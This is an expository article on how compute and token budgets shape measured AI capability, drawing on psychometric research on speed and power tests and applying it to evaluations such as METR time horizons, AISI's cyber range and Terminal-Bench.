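# Speed and power in measuring AI capability under different compute budgets

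## What speed tests, power tests and compute budgets are

Evaluators testing an AI model must set a compute budget, which limits how much computation the model may use on each task. The score can depend heavily on this budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must break into and steal data from. The task would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete it until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one), so all of them would have failed under a cap of 10 million.

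Time limits cause the same problem in tests of people, and researchers have run experiments on it since at least the 1920s. Their vocabulary is also useful for testing AI.

### Speed tests and power tests

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, separates how fast people work from how hard a problem they can solve. The psychologist Harold Gulliksen formalised the distinction in *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950). A pure speed test has items so easy that every taker could get all of them right, and a time limit so tight that nobody finishes. The score is the number of items completed. A page of two hundred single-digit sums with a two-minute limit comes close. An examiner could instead fix the number of sums and time each taker, which Gulliksen assumed would rank people the same way, apart from chance. A pure power test has a fixed set of items of rising difficulty and no time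 limit, and the score is the number correct. A book of chess problems that runs from beginner to master, worked through without a deadline, is roughly a power test.

Few real tests are purely speed tests or purely power tests. In *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?*, Stoevenbelt, Wicherts and colleagues (2022) analysed a typical mixture, called a speeded power test. University students had 20 minutes for 30 multiple-choice maths items, and the score counted correct answers, as on a power test. The designers of such a test want to measure power, but the time limit forces some students to give up accuracy or leave items blank. A low score is ambiguous because the student may have been unable to do the later problems or not reached them.

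Tests have time limits mostly for practical reasons. In his history of timed testing, the opening chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), Daniel Jurich points out that rooms and invigilators cost money. A common limit also makes test takers easier to compare. The first modern intelligence tests put little weight on speed. According to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, speed became an integral part of such tests when group testing arrived in the 1910s with the US Army's Alpha and Beta tests, arguably for efficiency more than for any theory of intelligence. Once a limit is in place, it is hard to relax. The foreword to Margolis and Feinberg describes a randomised experiment on a physician licensing exam, in which candidates scored higher with more time and the weakest gained most. But the exam already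 filled a whole day, and cutting questions to allow more time for each would have made it less reliable.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, argue that a test always measures ability at a particular speed, because the ability a person shows depends on how fast they work. This relationship is the person's speed-ability trade-off function.

### What a model spends when it works

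A language model writes its output one token at a time, and every token requires computation. Evaluators therefore usually measure inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, in tokens.

For a long task, the evaluator runs the model in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools such as a terminal, returns the results, and prompts the model for its next action. Each such cycle is a turn, and one continuous attempt at the task is a run, also called a trajectory or trial. The model processes the whole history of the run again on every turn, so input tokens accumulate even when it writes little. Providers use caching, which means they store the computation already done on earlier text and charge less to reuse it.

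A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Context compaction gets around that limit by replacing earlier turns with a summary the model writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, which helped them extend single runs in their main experiment to as many as 30 million tokens. They also fixed the reasoning effort, a setting that governs how many tokens a model uses to think before it acts or answers. They set it high and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model, separately from the budget for the whole run. Reporting only the total budget leaves out this per-call limit.

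An evaluator can also use the same budget in series or in parallel, for example by putting ten million tokens into one long run or into ten separate runs of a million each. A long run gives the model room to explore, notice a mistake and repair it, while parallel runs give it fresh starts. Evaluators often score parallel attempts by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

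Another common score is the time horizon, which is easy to misread because it refers to human time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The model's own working time isn't counted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and popularised this measure, explains that the calculation scores the model at a fixed level of spending, so a time horizon depends on a compute budget even when none is stated.

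### A time limit and a token limit

McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model at a single modest budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, "a timed exam". The comparison is fairly close, because models can run out of time just as exam candidates can leave items unreached. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share was 68% under one scaffold, Claude Code, and 18% under another, Gemini CLI, although different models ran in each.

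Terminal-Bench's limits, like many exam limits, were also set slightly arbitrarily. Task contributors based the time, memory and processor budgets on their own use, and sometimes set them too tight. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired the benchmark, they aimed for budgets at least one and a half times what the known-correct solution needs. That is enough for a taker who already has the solution, but may not be enough for one who must find it.

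They then raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, which mostly closed a gap of about 20 percentage points between two scaffolds running the same model, GPT-5.4. They interpreted the gap as a difference in speed rather than capability. A psychometrician would say much the same of two students who score differently on a timed test but equally when given enough time.

### Where the comparison fails

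Estimating a person's trade-off between speed and ability requires observations at several speeds, which ordinary testing does not supply, as Tijmstra and Bolsinova note. An examiner cannot sensibly give one person the same test at five different time limits, because the person will have seen the questions after the first sitting and will be tired of them by the fifth. In a 1923 experiment that Jurich describes, 122 people took the Army Alpha test in black pencil for the standard time, continued in blue for the same time again, and finished in red with no limit. Critics later objected that the untimed score included the timed one, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

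A model normally starts each run with no memory of the last. The evaluator can run it at one million tokens, then ten, then a hundred, repeat each several times to average out chance, and draw its score as a function of budget. (Within a run something like fatigue does occur. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a correct answer and then go on to a worse one.)

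In practice evaluators often save money by letting one long run continue and noting the token count at which it first succeeded, much like the coloured-pencil method. METR warns that this is equivalent to separate runs with different budgets only if the model's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects to happen. A person with a week to work plans differently from a person with a day, and a model that knows its budget might too, though METR considers the size of the effect unclear. Evaluations differ in what they tell the model about its budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable programs, the agent can check its remaining time and tokens at any point.

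The units also differ, since human exams are limited in minutes, while an AI evaluator can set the limit in tokens, dollars, turns or hours, with no fixed conversion between them. Hours and tokens rise together fairly consistently while a model only thinks. Once it uses tools, as *Timely Machine* (2026) explains, the elapsed time includes waiting for those tools, and a slow program can take an hour while using almost no tokens.

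Turns are an even rougher unit. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile apps, measured about 5,800 tokens per step for one agent and 56,400 for another, so an equal limit on steps gives the second nearly ten times as many tokens. Turns also tend to use more tokens later in a run, when there is more history to process. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raising the message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

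McFadyen and colleagues had difficulty comparing published evaluations because their limits were stated in different units. To convert the limits to tokens, they measured how many tokens their own runs had used when each published limit would have stopped them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, caps of 50 to 250 turns corresponded to 473,000 to 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns allowed about 34 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench, limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours corresponded to roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, or about seven times as many tokens for twenty times as much time. These figures are medians across six models in one scaffold, so they would not transfer exactly to other set-ups. Often the published sources gave no limit to convert. Of the 61 they checked, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no cap on turns.

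Tokens seem to be the natural unit, but evaluators count them by different rules. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) counts only the tokens that the model writes, in its reasoning and its answers. McFadyen and colleagues count input as well. *Agent in a Bottle* follows cost more closely by counting an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached input token as one-tenth of a fresh one. Suppose a run takes in 4.5 million cached tokens and 400,000 fresh ones, and writes 100,000. That run used 5 million tokens by a full count, about 1 million by the weights in *Agent in a Bottle*, and 100,000 by a count of output alone.

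*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which compares agents and humans over growing budgets, counts cached tokens in full. It argues that over a long run, the totals with and without full counting grow in proportion, so the choice shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. That seems right for a single agent. But the size of the shift may differ between agents, so the counting rule could still affect which of two agents appears to use fewer tokens.

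A budget set in money puts every resource on one scale, and METR treats money as the natural unit for comparing agents with people, whose time also has a price. A money budget can include the cost of any experiments the agent runs, which a token count misses. Its drawback is that what it buys changes as prices change. AISI points out that larger token budgets become affordable as the cost per token falls, so a score "at $100" can rise from one year to the next with no change in the model. Some evaluators avoid relying on a single unit by capping several at once. *Agent in a Bottle* stops a run at 10 hours or 5 million weighted tokens, whichever comes first.

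Finally, a deadline limits how much work one person can do, but an evaluator can get more work from a model in the same time by running a hundred copies at once. Ten copies that each work for an hour use ten hours' worth of tokens. Submitting the best of their answers only works if somebody can tell which one is best. Several short runs also can't always replace a long one. If The Last Ones takes 30 million tokens in a single run, ten runs of 3 million would use the same number of tokens and probably all fail.

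*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* concludes from such complications that a measured success rate applies only to the stated combination of tasks, scaffold, protocol and budget, and is not an intrinsic property of the model. Yet people who read benchmark scores mostly want to know about the model. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is assuming a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it.

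Suppose a model completes The Last Ones with 30 million tokens and fails with 10 million. One evaluator might say that the model can do the task, because it did so once. Another might say that it can do the task with the larger budget but not the smaller one. A third might report the chance of success at each budget instead of answering yes or no. All three could accept the same measurements and still disagree about the model, because they disagree about what it means to say that a model "can" do a task.

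## How psychometrics separates speed from ability

The distinction between speed and power is older than Gulliksen's 1950 definitions. In *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability*, Kyllonen and Zu (2016) cite *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926) by Edward Thorndike and colleagues. Thorndike used "level" to mean how difficult a task a person can manage.

In 1937 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone imagined one person facing tasks of every difficulty with every amount of time, and drew the person's chance of success as a surface over difficulty and time. The surface falls as the task gets harder and rises as time increases. Thurstone defined the person's ability, or level, as the difficulty at which the chance of success would be one half "in infinite time".

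That definition gives a finite number only if extra time eventually stops helping, and later statistical models make different assumptions about whether it does. Van der Linden (2009) compares two of these models in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*. Both use the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In Edward Roskam's model, the logarithm of the odds is the person's ability, plus the logarithm of the time spent, minus the item's difficulty. Given enough time, anyone would therefore solve any item, and ability as Thurstone defined it would be infinite for everyone. Wang and Hanson instead subtract a penalty for haste that shrinks to zero as time grows. The chance of success then rises towards a ceiling that depends on the person and the item, so Thurstone's definition gives a finite number. Wang and Hanson thought that Roskam's model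 suited speed tests and theirs suited tests that mix speed and power.

### The hierarchical model

Van der Linden objected that Thurstone explained success using the person's ability and the item's difficulty but did not explain how long the person took. His own approach uses one equation for the time a person takes and another for whether the answer is right.

The time equation starts from the difference between taking less time and working faster. Suppose one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but may well have worked faster, because the longer sum involves more work. Speed is the amount of work divided by the time. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and adding some random variation gives

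$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_i - \tau_j + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma_i^2)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the time person $j$ takes on item $i$. The item's time intensity, $\beta_i$, is the amount of work it requires, and $\tau_j$ is the person's speed, both on a logarithmic scale. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is normally distributed random variation with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The times are therefore lognormally distributed, with a long tail on the slow side. This fits real response times, since an answer takes some minimum time but can always take longer.

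The equation for accuracy is a standard one from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that predicts each answer from properties of the person and the item:

$$\Pr(U_{ij}=1) = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

$U_{ij}$ is 1 if person $j$ answers item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The person's ability is $\theta_j$ and the item's difficulty is $b_i$. The discrimination, $a_i$, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and $c_i$ is the chance that a person with no ability guesses right. The fraction is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When $c_i = 0$, a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly, as in Thurstone's definition.

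The two equations share no quantities. A long sum has a high time intensity but isn't much more difficult than a short one, so each item needs separate values for time intensity and difficulty. Van der Linden's model is called "hierarchical" because it connects the equations only at a second level, where speed and ability may correlate across people, and time intensity and difficulty may correlate across items.

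The model assumes that each person keeps a roughly constant speed throughout the test. Van der Linden and colleagues checked this on an accountancy exam that presented its questions in random order. People were slightly slower at the start, by at most 1.3 seconds on average, on questions that typically took about a minute.

### Fast people and people who speed up

When researchers fitted the hierarchical model to real tests, the correlation between speed and ability varied from test to test. Van der Linden lists 0.30 for the accountancy exam, 0.04 for a military arithmetic test, −0.25 for the quantitative section of a business school admission test, and −0.65 for a test of knowledge about the natural world. He suspects that more able people manage their time better, hurrying when the limit is tight and slowing down when time is plentiful.

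These numbers don't show what would happen if one person sped up. Suppose a strong student gets 90% of items right at a minute each and 80% at half a minute, while a weak student gets 60% right at two minutes each and 50% at one minute. Each student is less accurate when working faster. But if the strong student chooses half a minute and the weak student two minutes, the faster student is also the more accurate one, with 80% right compared with 60%. Van der Linden concludes that a researcher can demonstrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy only by making the same person work faster or slower.

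He writes a person's speed-ability trade-off as a function, $\theta_j = \theta_j(\tau)$, which normally falls as speed $\tau$ rises. Speed is the input because people can choose their pace but have to accept the accuracy that results. Strictly, the curve is an upper limit, since an unmotivated person can always do worse. An ordinary test reveals one point on each person's curve, at whatever pace that person adopted.

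In *Assessing the speed–accuracy tradeoff in psychological testing using experimental manipulations*, Alfers, Gittler and colleagues (2025) gave 1,305 applicants for air traffic controller training a spatial ability test and used different instructions to make each applicant work at different speeds. Most applicants were less accurate when they worked faster, but some lost more accuracy than others.

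Researchers who rely on natural changes of pace during a test get messier results. Mutak, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test*, analysed data from PISA, the international survey of school students, and found that slowing down did not go with better answers for everyone. Their explanations include wandering attention, which makes a student slower and less accurate, and growing familiarity with the questions, which makes a student faster and more accurate. Such cases don't contradict the trade-off, because something other than the pace has changed, but they make it hard to recover a person's curve from a single sitting.

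If the curves differ in steepness, they can cross. For example, Petra might get 57% of the items right at the pace a one-hour limit requires and 73% at the pace for two hours, while Quentin might get 50% and 80%. Petra would do better in the one-hour exam and Quentin in the two-hour exam. More careful marking could not determine which of them is better "at the subject", because their order depends on the time limit. Tijmstra and Bolsinova give a similar example with three hypothetical people whose order changes with the speed required. These examples don't show how often real people's curves cross. The differences that Alfers and colleagues found make crossing possible, but curves can differ in slope and still not meet within the range of speeds that exams use.

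### Ability at a target speed

Most exams are speeded power tests, with a limit that makes some people hurry. According to Tijmstra and Bolsinova, examiners often treat that limit as a nuisance and interpret the score as if it measured what people could do with all the time they wanted. They argue that the limit should be part of the definition. The usual instructions ask people to complete every item and to do each as well as possible. Together these imply a pace, roughly the slowest at which a person can still expect to finish. Tijmstra and Bolsinova suggest the pace that gives a 90% chance of finishing, and call it the target speed, $\tau^*$. The target ability, $\theta^*_j$, is the ability that person $j$ would show at that speed. (Mutak and colleagues use "target ability" for almost the opposite, the highest level a person could reach at any speed.)

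With guessing left out, and in van der Linden's symbols, their equation is

$$\Pr(U_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i\left(\theta^*_j + h_j(\tau^*-\tau_j) - b_i\right)}}$$

The new term $h_j(\tau^*-\tau_j)$ is the ability that person $j$ gains by working more slowly than the target speed. It is zero at the target speed and can differ between people. Adding it to $\theta^*_j$ gives the person's whole trade-off function.

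Suppose a person has a 50% chance of success on an item with discrimination 1 at the target speed, and the gain in ability from working more slowly is linear with slope $\gamma$, so that $h_j(\tau^*-\tau_j) = \gamma(\tau^*-\tau_j)$. Because speed is on a logarithmic scale, working at half the speed lowers $\tau_j$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With a slope of 1.65, the person gains 1.14 units of ability and the chance of success rises to about 76%. With a slope of 3.3, the gain is 2.29 units and the chance rises to about 91%. Each doubling of the time multiplies the odds of success by about 3 with the smaller slope and about 10 with the larger.

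The figure of 3.3 comes from an experiment by Goldhammer, Steinwascher and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling individual response time effects between and within experimental speed conditions*. Tijmstra and Bolsinova consider it realistic for simple tasks under strict time limits, and they halved it for ordinary ability tests, where they expected a weaker trade-off. The straight line is also a simplification. It has no ceiling, so it has the same problem as Roskam's formula and can be roughly right only near the target speed. Tijmstra and Bolsinova expect real curves to level off.

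The definition matters in practice when people run out of time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova imagine three respondents, A, B and C, who have the same trade-off function and take the same test of 20 equally difficult items. A works at the target speed and finishes. B and C start at a slower, more comfortable pace and have done only 9 items when 90% of the time has gone. B then rushes through the remaining 11 items. C keeps the same pace, finishes one more item and leaves 10 blank. All three have the same target ability by construction, so a fair scoring method should give them the same estimate.

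Examiners have three main ways to handle C's blanks:

- They can treat the missing items as if C had never been set them. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress does this. C's score then rests on 10 answers given at a comfortable pace and comes out too high. B, who followed the instructions and finished, gets a much lower score than C.
- They can mark the blanks wrong, which is what most test takers expect. B and C then come out closer together, though not necessarily level with A. A milder version gives credit for the blanks at the rate that pure guessing would earn.
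- They can use the number of unreached items as evidence about ability, by estimating how the two go together across all test takers. But that is a relationship between people. What C's examiner needs to know is how C would have done at a faster pace.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova compared the three methods by simulating 5,000 respondents taking a 40-item test with a 20-minute limit. Half worked at the target speed and half worked more slowly. The researchers varied the slope (1.65 or 3.3), the share of answers missing overall (about 5% or 10%), and whether the slow group also tended to be less able. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of the eight resulting conditions. The table gives the range of results across these conditions. A bias of 0.47 means the method overestimated the slow group's target ability by almost half a standard deviation.

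| Treatment of unreached items | Average bias for slow respondents | Correlation of estimates with target ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | +0.11 to +0.47 | 0.76 to 0.93 |
| Number unreached used as a predictor | +0.10 to +0.47 | 0.76 to 0.93 |
| Marked wrong | −0.06 to +0.18 | 0.89 to 0.94 |

Marking the blanks wrong produced the smallest bias in every condition. Correcting for the number of unreached items worked better than ignoring them only where faster respondents also showed higher ability. Elsewhere, the correction mostly shifted estimates in the wrong direction, as expected, because the method infers one person's trade-off from differences between people.

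The simulation's settings explain why the crude method of marking blanks wrong does so well. Suppose people working at the target speed have an even chance on each item. Someone who works at that speed finishes all 40 items and gets about 20 right. Someone who works 20% more slowly finishes about 34. With the shallower slope, this person also gets about 20 right, so marking the blanks wrong almost exactly cancels the advantage of working slowly. With the steeper slope, the person gets about 23 right and still benefits from working slowly. At half the target speed, however, a person would finish only about 21 items and get 16 or 19 right, depending on the slope, and marking the blanks wrong would be too harsh. The method doesn't take into account anyone's actual curve, so it corrects by the right amount only by luck.

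The simulation can't show that target ability is the right thing to measure, because it counts any departure from target ability as an error. An examiner who wants to know what C could do without a clock would find C's 10 unhurried answers more informative than A's 20 hurried ones. Tijmstra and Bolsinova reply that this examiner is using the wrong test, since the limit stops people who obey the instructions from showing their best, and ignoring the blanks rewards those who disobey. That seems right, but it only supports matching the test to the question and doesn't settle which question is worth asking. They acknowledge this and recommend different tests for different purposes. To measure performance without time constraints, they recommend a test as close to a pure power test as possible. To measure performance at a common speed, they recommend a separate time limit for each item. A third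 option is to tell people in advance that blanks count as wrong and let them choose their own pace. The test then measures how well they do under that rule.

### Do timed and untimed tests measure the same thing?

If everyone's curve had the same shape, a time limit would lower all scores without changing the ranking, and the choice of limit would hardly matter. Several experiments offer evidence on whether the choice affects rankings.

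One approach is to test whether a time limit makes reasoning scores correlate more strongly with mental speed. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) describes two earlier experiments with different results. Vernon and Kantor gave timed intelligence tests to half of their participants and untimed ones to the other half. The scores correlated with reaction speed about equally in both groups. Wilhelm and Schulze gave 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests, along with paper-and-pencil tests of clerical speed. Clerical speed correlated with both kinds of reasoning score, but more strongly with the timed kind. Wilhelm and Schulze concluded that a timed reasoning score combines reasoning and speed.

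Borter and colleagues gave 200 people aged 17 to 30 a reasoning test with a limit of three or four minutes per part. Participants also did a reaction task that showed one, two or four boxes, and they pressed a key when a plus sign appeared in one of them. People who reacted faster reasoned better, with a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and reasoning. The researchers then used the increase in unanswered questions towards the end of each part to statistically separate out the effect of the time limit. The correlation weakened only to −0.32, so the time limit can't account for most of the link between speed and reasoning.

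Borter and colleagues also split reaction time into a basic part, common to all versions of the task, and a part that grows with the number of boxes. Reasoning with the time-limit effect removed correlated with the part that grows (−0.48) and hardly at all with the basic part (−0.07). The time-limit effect correlated with the basic part (−0.29) and hardly at all with the part that grows (−0.02). The limit therefore seems to make scores depend partly on things like alertness and quick key-pressing, which have little to do with reasoning. But nobody in this study took the reasoning test without a limit, and Borter and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the time-limit effect probably also picks up fatigue and learning during the test.

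A more direct approach is to give the same people similar items with and without time limits. Goldhammer and Kröhne (2014), in *Controlling individuals' time spent on task in speeded performance measures*, had 205 high school students recognise words and tell figures apart, once at their own pace and several times with a sound that required an immediate answer. Students who did well under one time limit tended to do well under the others, but their timed and untimed results correlated only weakly. The correlation rose when the researchers accounted for how long each student had spent in the untimed condition, so part of the disagreement arose because some students had chosen to take longer than others.

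One of the better arguments for time limits is that people differ in how long they are willing to keep trying, so removing the limit doesn't put everyone on an equal footing.

*Controlling speed in component skills of reading improves the explanation of reading* (Goldhammer, Kroehne and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the argument with data from a larger experiment on 888 German students aged about 15 or 16. The students judged whether strings of letters were real words and whether sentences such as "Snails are fast" were true. In the timed version, a word stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second and a sentence for one and a half seconds. A beep then sounded, and the student had 0.3 seconds to answer.

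Ability in the untimed version accounted for only 29% of the differences in timed ability for words and 37% for sentences. Adding the students' untimed speed raised these figures to 44% and 52%, although untimed speed on its own accounted for almost nothing. Timed scores were more reliable, at 0.85 against 0.71 for words and 0.81 against 0.69 for sentences, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. Together, the two timed scores accounted for 55% of the differences in how well students understood longer texts, compared with 36% for the two untimed ability scores and 45% for untimed ability and speed combined. Timed scores predicted comprehension better, according to Goldhammer and colleagues, because readers who recognise words quickly have more attention left for what the text means.

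These results don't automatically carry over to difficult problems. The items were so easy that, without time pressure, students had little room to differ in accuracy. The "untimed" version wasn't a power test, since students were told to work as quickly as possible while avoiding mistakes. The beep also controlled their timing imperfectly, with only 66% of answers to words and 58% of answers to sentences falling within the 0.3 seconds allowed.

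Even perfect timing might not have fixed the students' speed. In *Can Response Speed Be Fixed Experimentally*, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2015) welcomed this kind of experiment but questioned whether it holds speed constant. A signal controls when students answer, but one student may have finished thinking well before it, while another has run out of time and guesses.

The arguments against time limits are mostly about how pressure affects people. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded*, a review combined with an experiment, lists six possible effects. Time pressure makes people skip items, adds a speed factor to the score, and limits how long they can spend on an answer. It can also change how they think, affect their anxiety and motivation, and have all these effects more strongly on some people than on others.

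Some evidence also suggests that long thinking can be a sign of ability. Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues (2023), in *Faster ≠ Smarter*, gave 514 children, about ten years old on average, 29 balance puzzles with no time limit. When they got a puzzle wrong, more able children had spent longer on it than less able ones, especially if its difficulty was close to their own level. On a timed test, that extra time would have left less for later puzzles, so a child who persists with a hard item could lose marks on easier ones.

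The evidence suggests that a time limit can change how test-takers rank as well as how high they score. The change appears largest for very easy items under very tight limits. It looks smaller for reasoning tests with ordinary limits, though fewer studies of these tests compare timed and untimed scores directly.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of this statistical work makes up for data that examiners don't have. An AI evaluator can run the same model at many budgets and plot the gain from extra time, which Tijmstra and Bolsinova had to assume. The evaluator can also check whether the curve flattens, as Thurstone's definition requires, and whether two models' curves cross.

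The warning about correlations applies to AI models as well. Newer models might both reason at greater length and know more, so a correlation between token use and benchmark scores across models doesn't show that any of them would improve with more tokens. Failed runs also tend to be longer than successful ones, but that doesn't show that long reasoning does harm. In studies of people, wrong answers take more time than right ones, and Tancoš and colleagues note that this may be partly an artefact, since the hardest items take longest and produce the most errors. To find out what extra budget does, the evaluator has to change the budget while keeping the model and tasks the same.

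Van der Linden remarks that it isn't clear whether Thurstone's time axis meant the time allowed or the time taken. AI evaluators have to choose between the two, because a model may submit its answer after using only a tenth of its token budget. The evaluator sets the budget, but the model's behaviour determines how much of it is used, just as students in an untimed test choose how long to persist. Plotting score against tokens allowed therefore avoids the confusion that the experiment was meant to remove, while plotting it against tokens used brings that confusion back.

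Van der Linden noted that people can perform below their best if they aren't trying. A model can also score below its best if the scaffold is poor or the prompt is confusing, so a measured curve gives a lower bound on what the model could do at each budget.

Finally, a run that stops at its cap produces missing data, as respondent C's ten blank answers do. The evaluator can count it as a failure, leave it out, or estimate how it would have ended. Unlike C's examiner, the evaluator can also pay for more tokens and let the run continue.

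## View one: capability is what a model can do with ample resources

On this view, a model that completes The Last Ones with 30 million tokens can do the task, and its failures with 10 million show only that 10 million was too few. Evaluators should make their tests as close to power tests as their resources allow, and report the highest score on the model's capability curve, the graph of its score against its budget.

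The argument for this view is that success is clearer evidence about ability than failure. A model that completes a task without cheating or a lucky guess can do the task, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluator may have stopped it too soon. Evaluators can rule out having stopped too soon only by raising the resource limit.

This matters most for safety. Suppose a developer plans to release a model with light safeguards if tests show it can't break into a company network. That conclusion has to hold for everyone who might use the model, including an attacker willing to spend a hundred times what the evaluator spent. A test capped at 10 million tokens only shows what the model can do within that limit. If the developer overestimates the model, it would add some unnecessary safeguards, but if it underestimates the model, it could release a dangerous one with too few.

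Evaluators have often had room to spend more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, priced an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a person for the same task. For an eight-hour task, a tenth is about $115. Spending more on the failed runs would therefore have been cheap by human standards, though it might not have made them succeed. Kwa and colleagues also put limited work into elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

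### Thurstone's ability and METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon has almost the same form as Thurstone's definition of ability. Both look for the point at which the chance of success is one half, but METR measures difficulty by task length and gives the model a finite budget instead of infinite time. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, $t_{\text{task}}$. They then fitted this equation for each model:

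$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot\beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ determines how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals $h_{\text{agent}}$, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the time horizon. Apart from the guessing parameter, this is close to van der Linden's equation for accuracy, with $\log h_{\text{agent}}$ as the ability and $\log t_{\text{task}}$ as the difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) likewise treats the method as an application of item response theory. METR's method differs mainly in taking difficulty from human working times, instead of estimating it from the test takers' answers, and in giving each model, instead of each item, its own slope.

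Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon might succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks. The same curve relating success to task length would give it about a 23% chance on an eight-hour task.

The compute a model uses corresponds to the time a test taker uses in Thurstone's definition. METR has to cap that compute, but its definition still gives the same answer as Thurstone's if the model's score stops rising before the budget runs out. Tijmstra and Bolsinova similarly suggest that a power test can measure a person's ability at any pace slow enough that slowing down further wouldn't help.

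Kwa and colleagues reported that they had met this condition, with "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate". All the models in their cost analysis did better with more tokens, and most levelled off far below the maximum. But the analysis left out o3, which had the longest horizon in the paper, at about 110 minutes. The plateaus also depended on the scaffold, since a model can level off in one scaffold and keep improving in another. They acknowledged that their scaffolds made limited use of inference-time compute, and that in earlier research, taking the best of several attempts had substantially improved results on some of the tasks.

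METR's more recent account of its method is vaguer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has entries up to May 2026, each run goes "up to a token and time limit", and staff then check whether the model had a sufficient token budget. METR doesn't define "sufficient" there or mention a plateau. It says the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, follows the original methodology, so the practice may not have changed. But "sufficient" could also mean that few runs hit the limit, which would be a weaker check because an agent that gives up early never reaches it.

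A power test also needs some items that even the strongest test taker can't solve. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a larger token budget can't make them reliable.

### The "adequate labor" argument

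Joel Becker and a co-author (2026) argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher...* that tight token limits hold down scores on many benchmarks, not just on METR's tasks. They consider a budget "adequate" if a model can keep spending tokens until its performance plateaus or, for readers who care about cost, until it has spent more than a human would on the same task. They had expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, to flatten as models made more attempts, but the scores kept rising. They don't blame benchmark authors, who often can't afford long runs.

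One of their cases comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In this benchmark, an AI agent must post-train a small base model on its own, given a target such as a set of maths problems, one high-end graphics processor and 10 hours. The best agent in the original results, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models scored 51.1%.

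Becker and the co-author think some of these agents could probably have done better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, and longer runs tended to score higher. Even 10 full hours would have cost orders of magnitude less than the official post-training. The gap between 23.2% and 51.1% therefore reflects a difference in resources as well as in skill. However, Rank and colleagues point out that the comparison also favours the agents in one respect, because each agent could train for a single benchmark while the developers had to produce a model that was good at many things.

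The link between longer runs and higher scores is weak evidence that more time would help, since the agents that worked longer may have been better agents. Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit, which is a better test. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving after ten hours.

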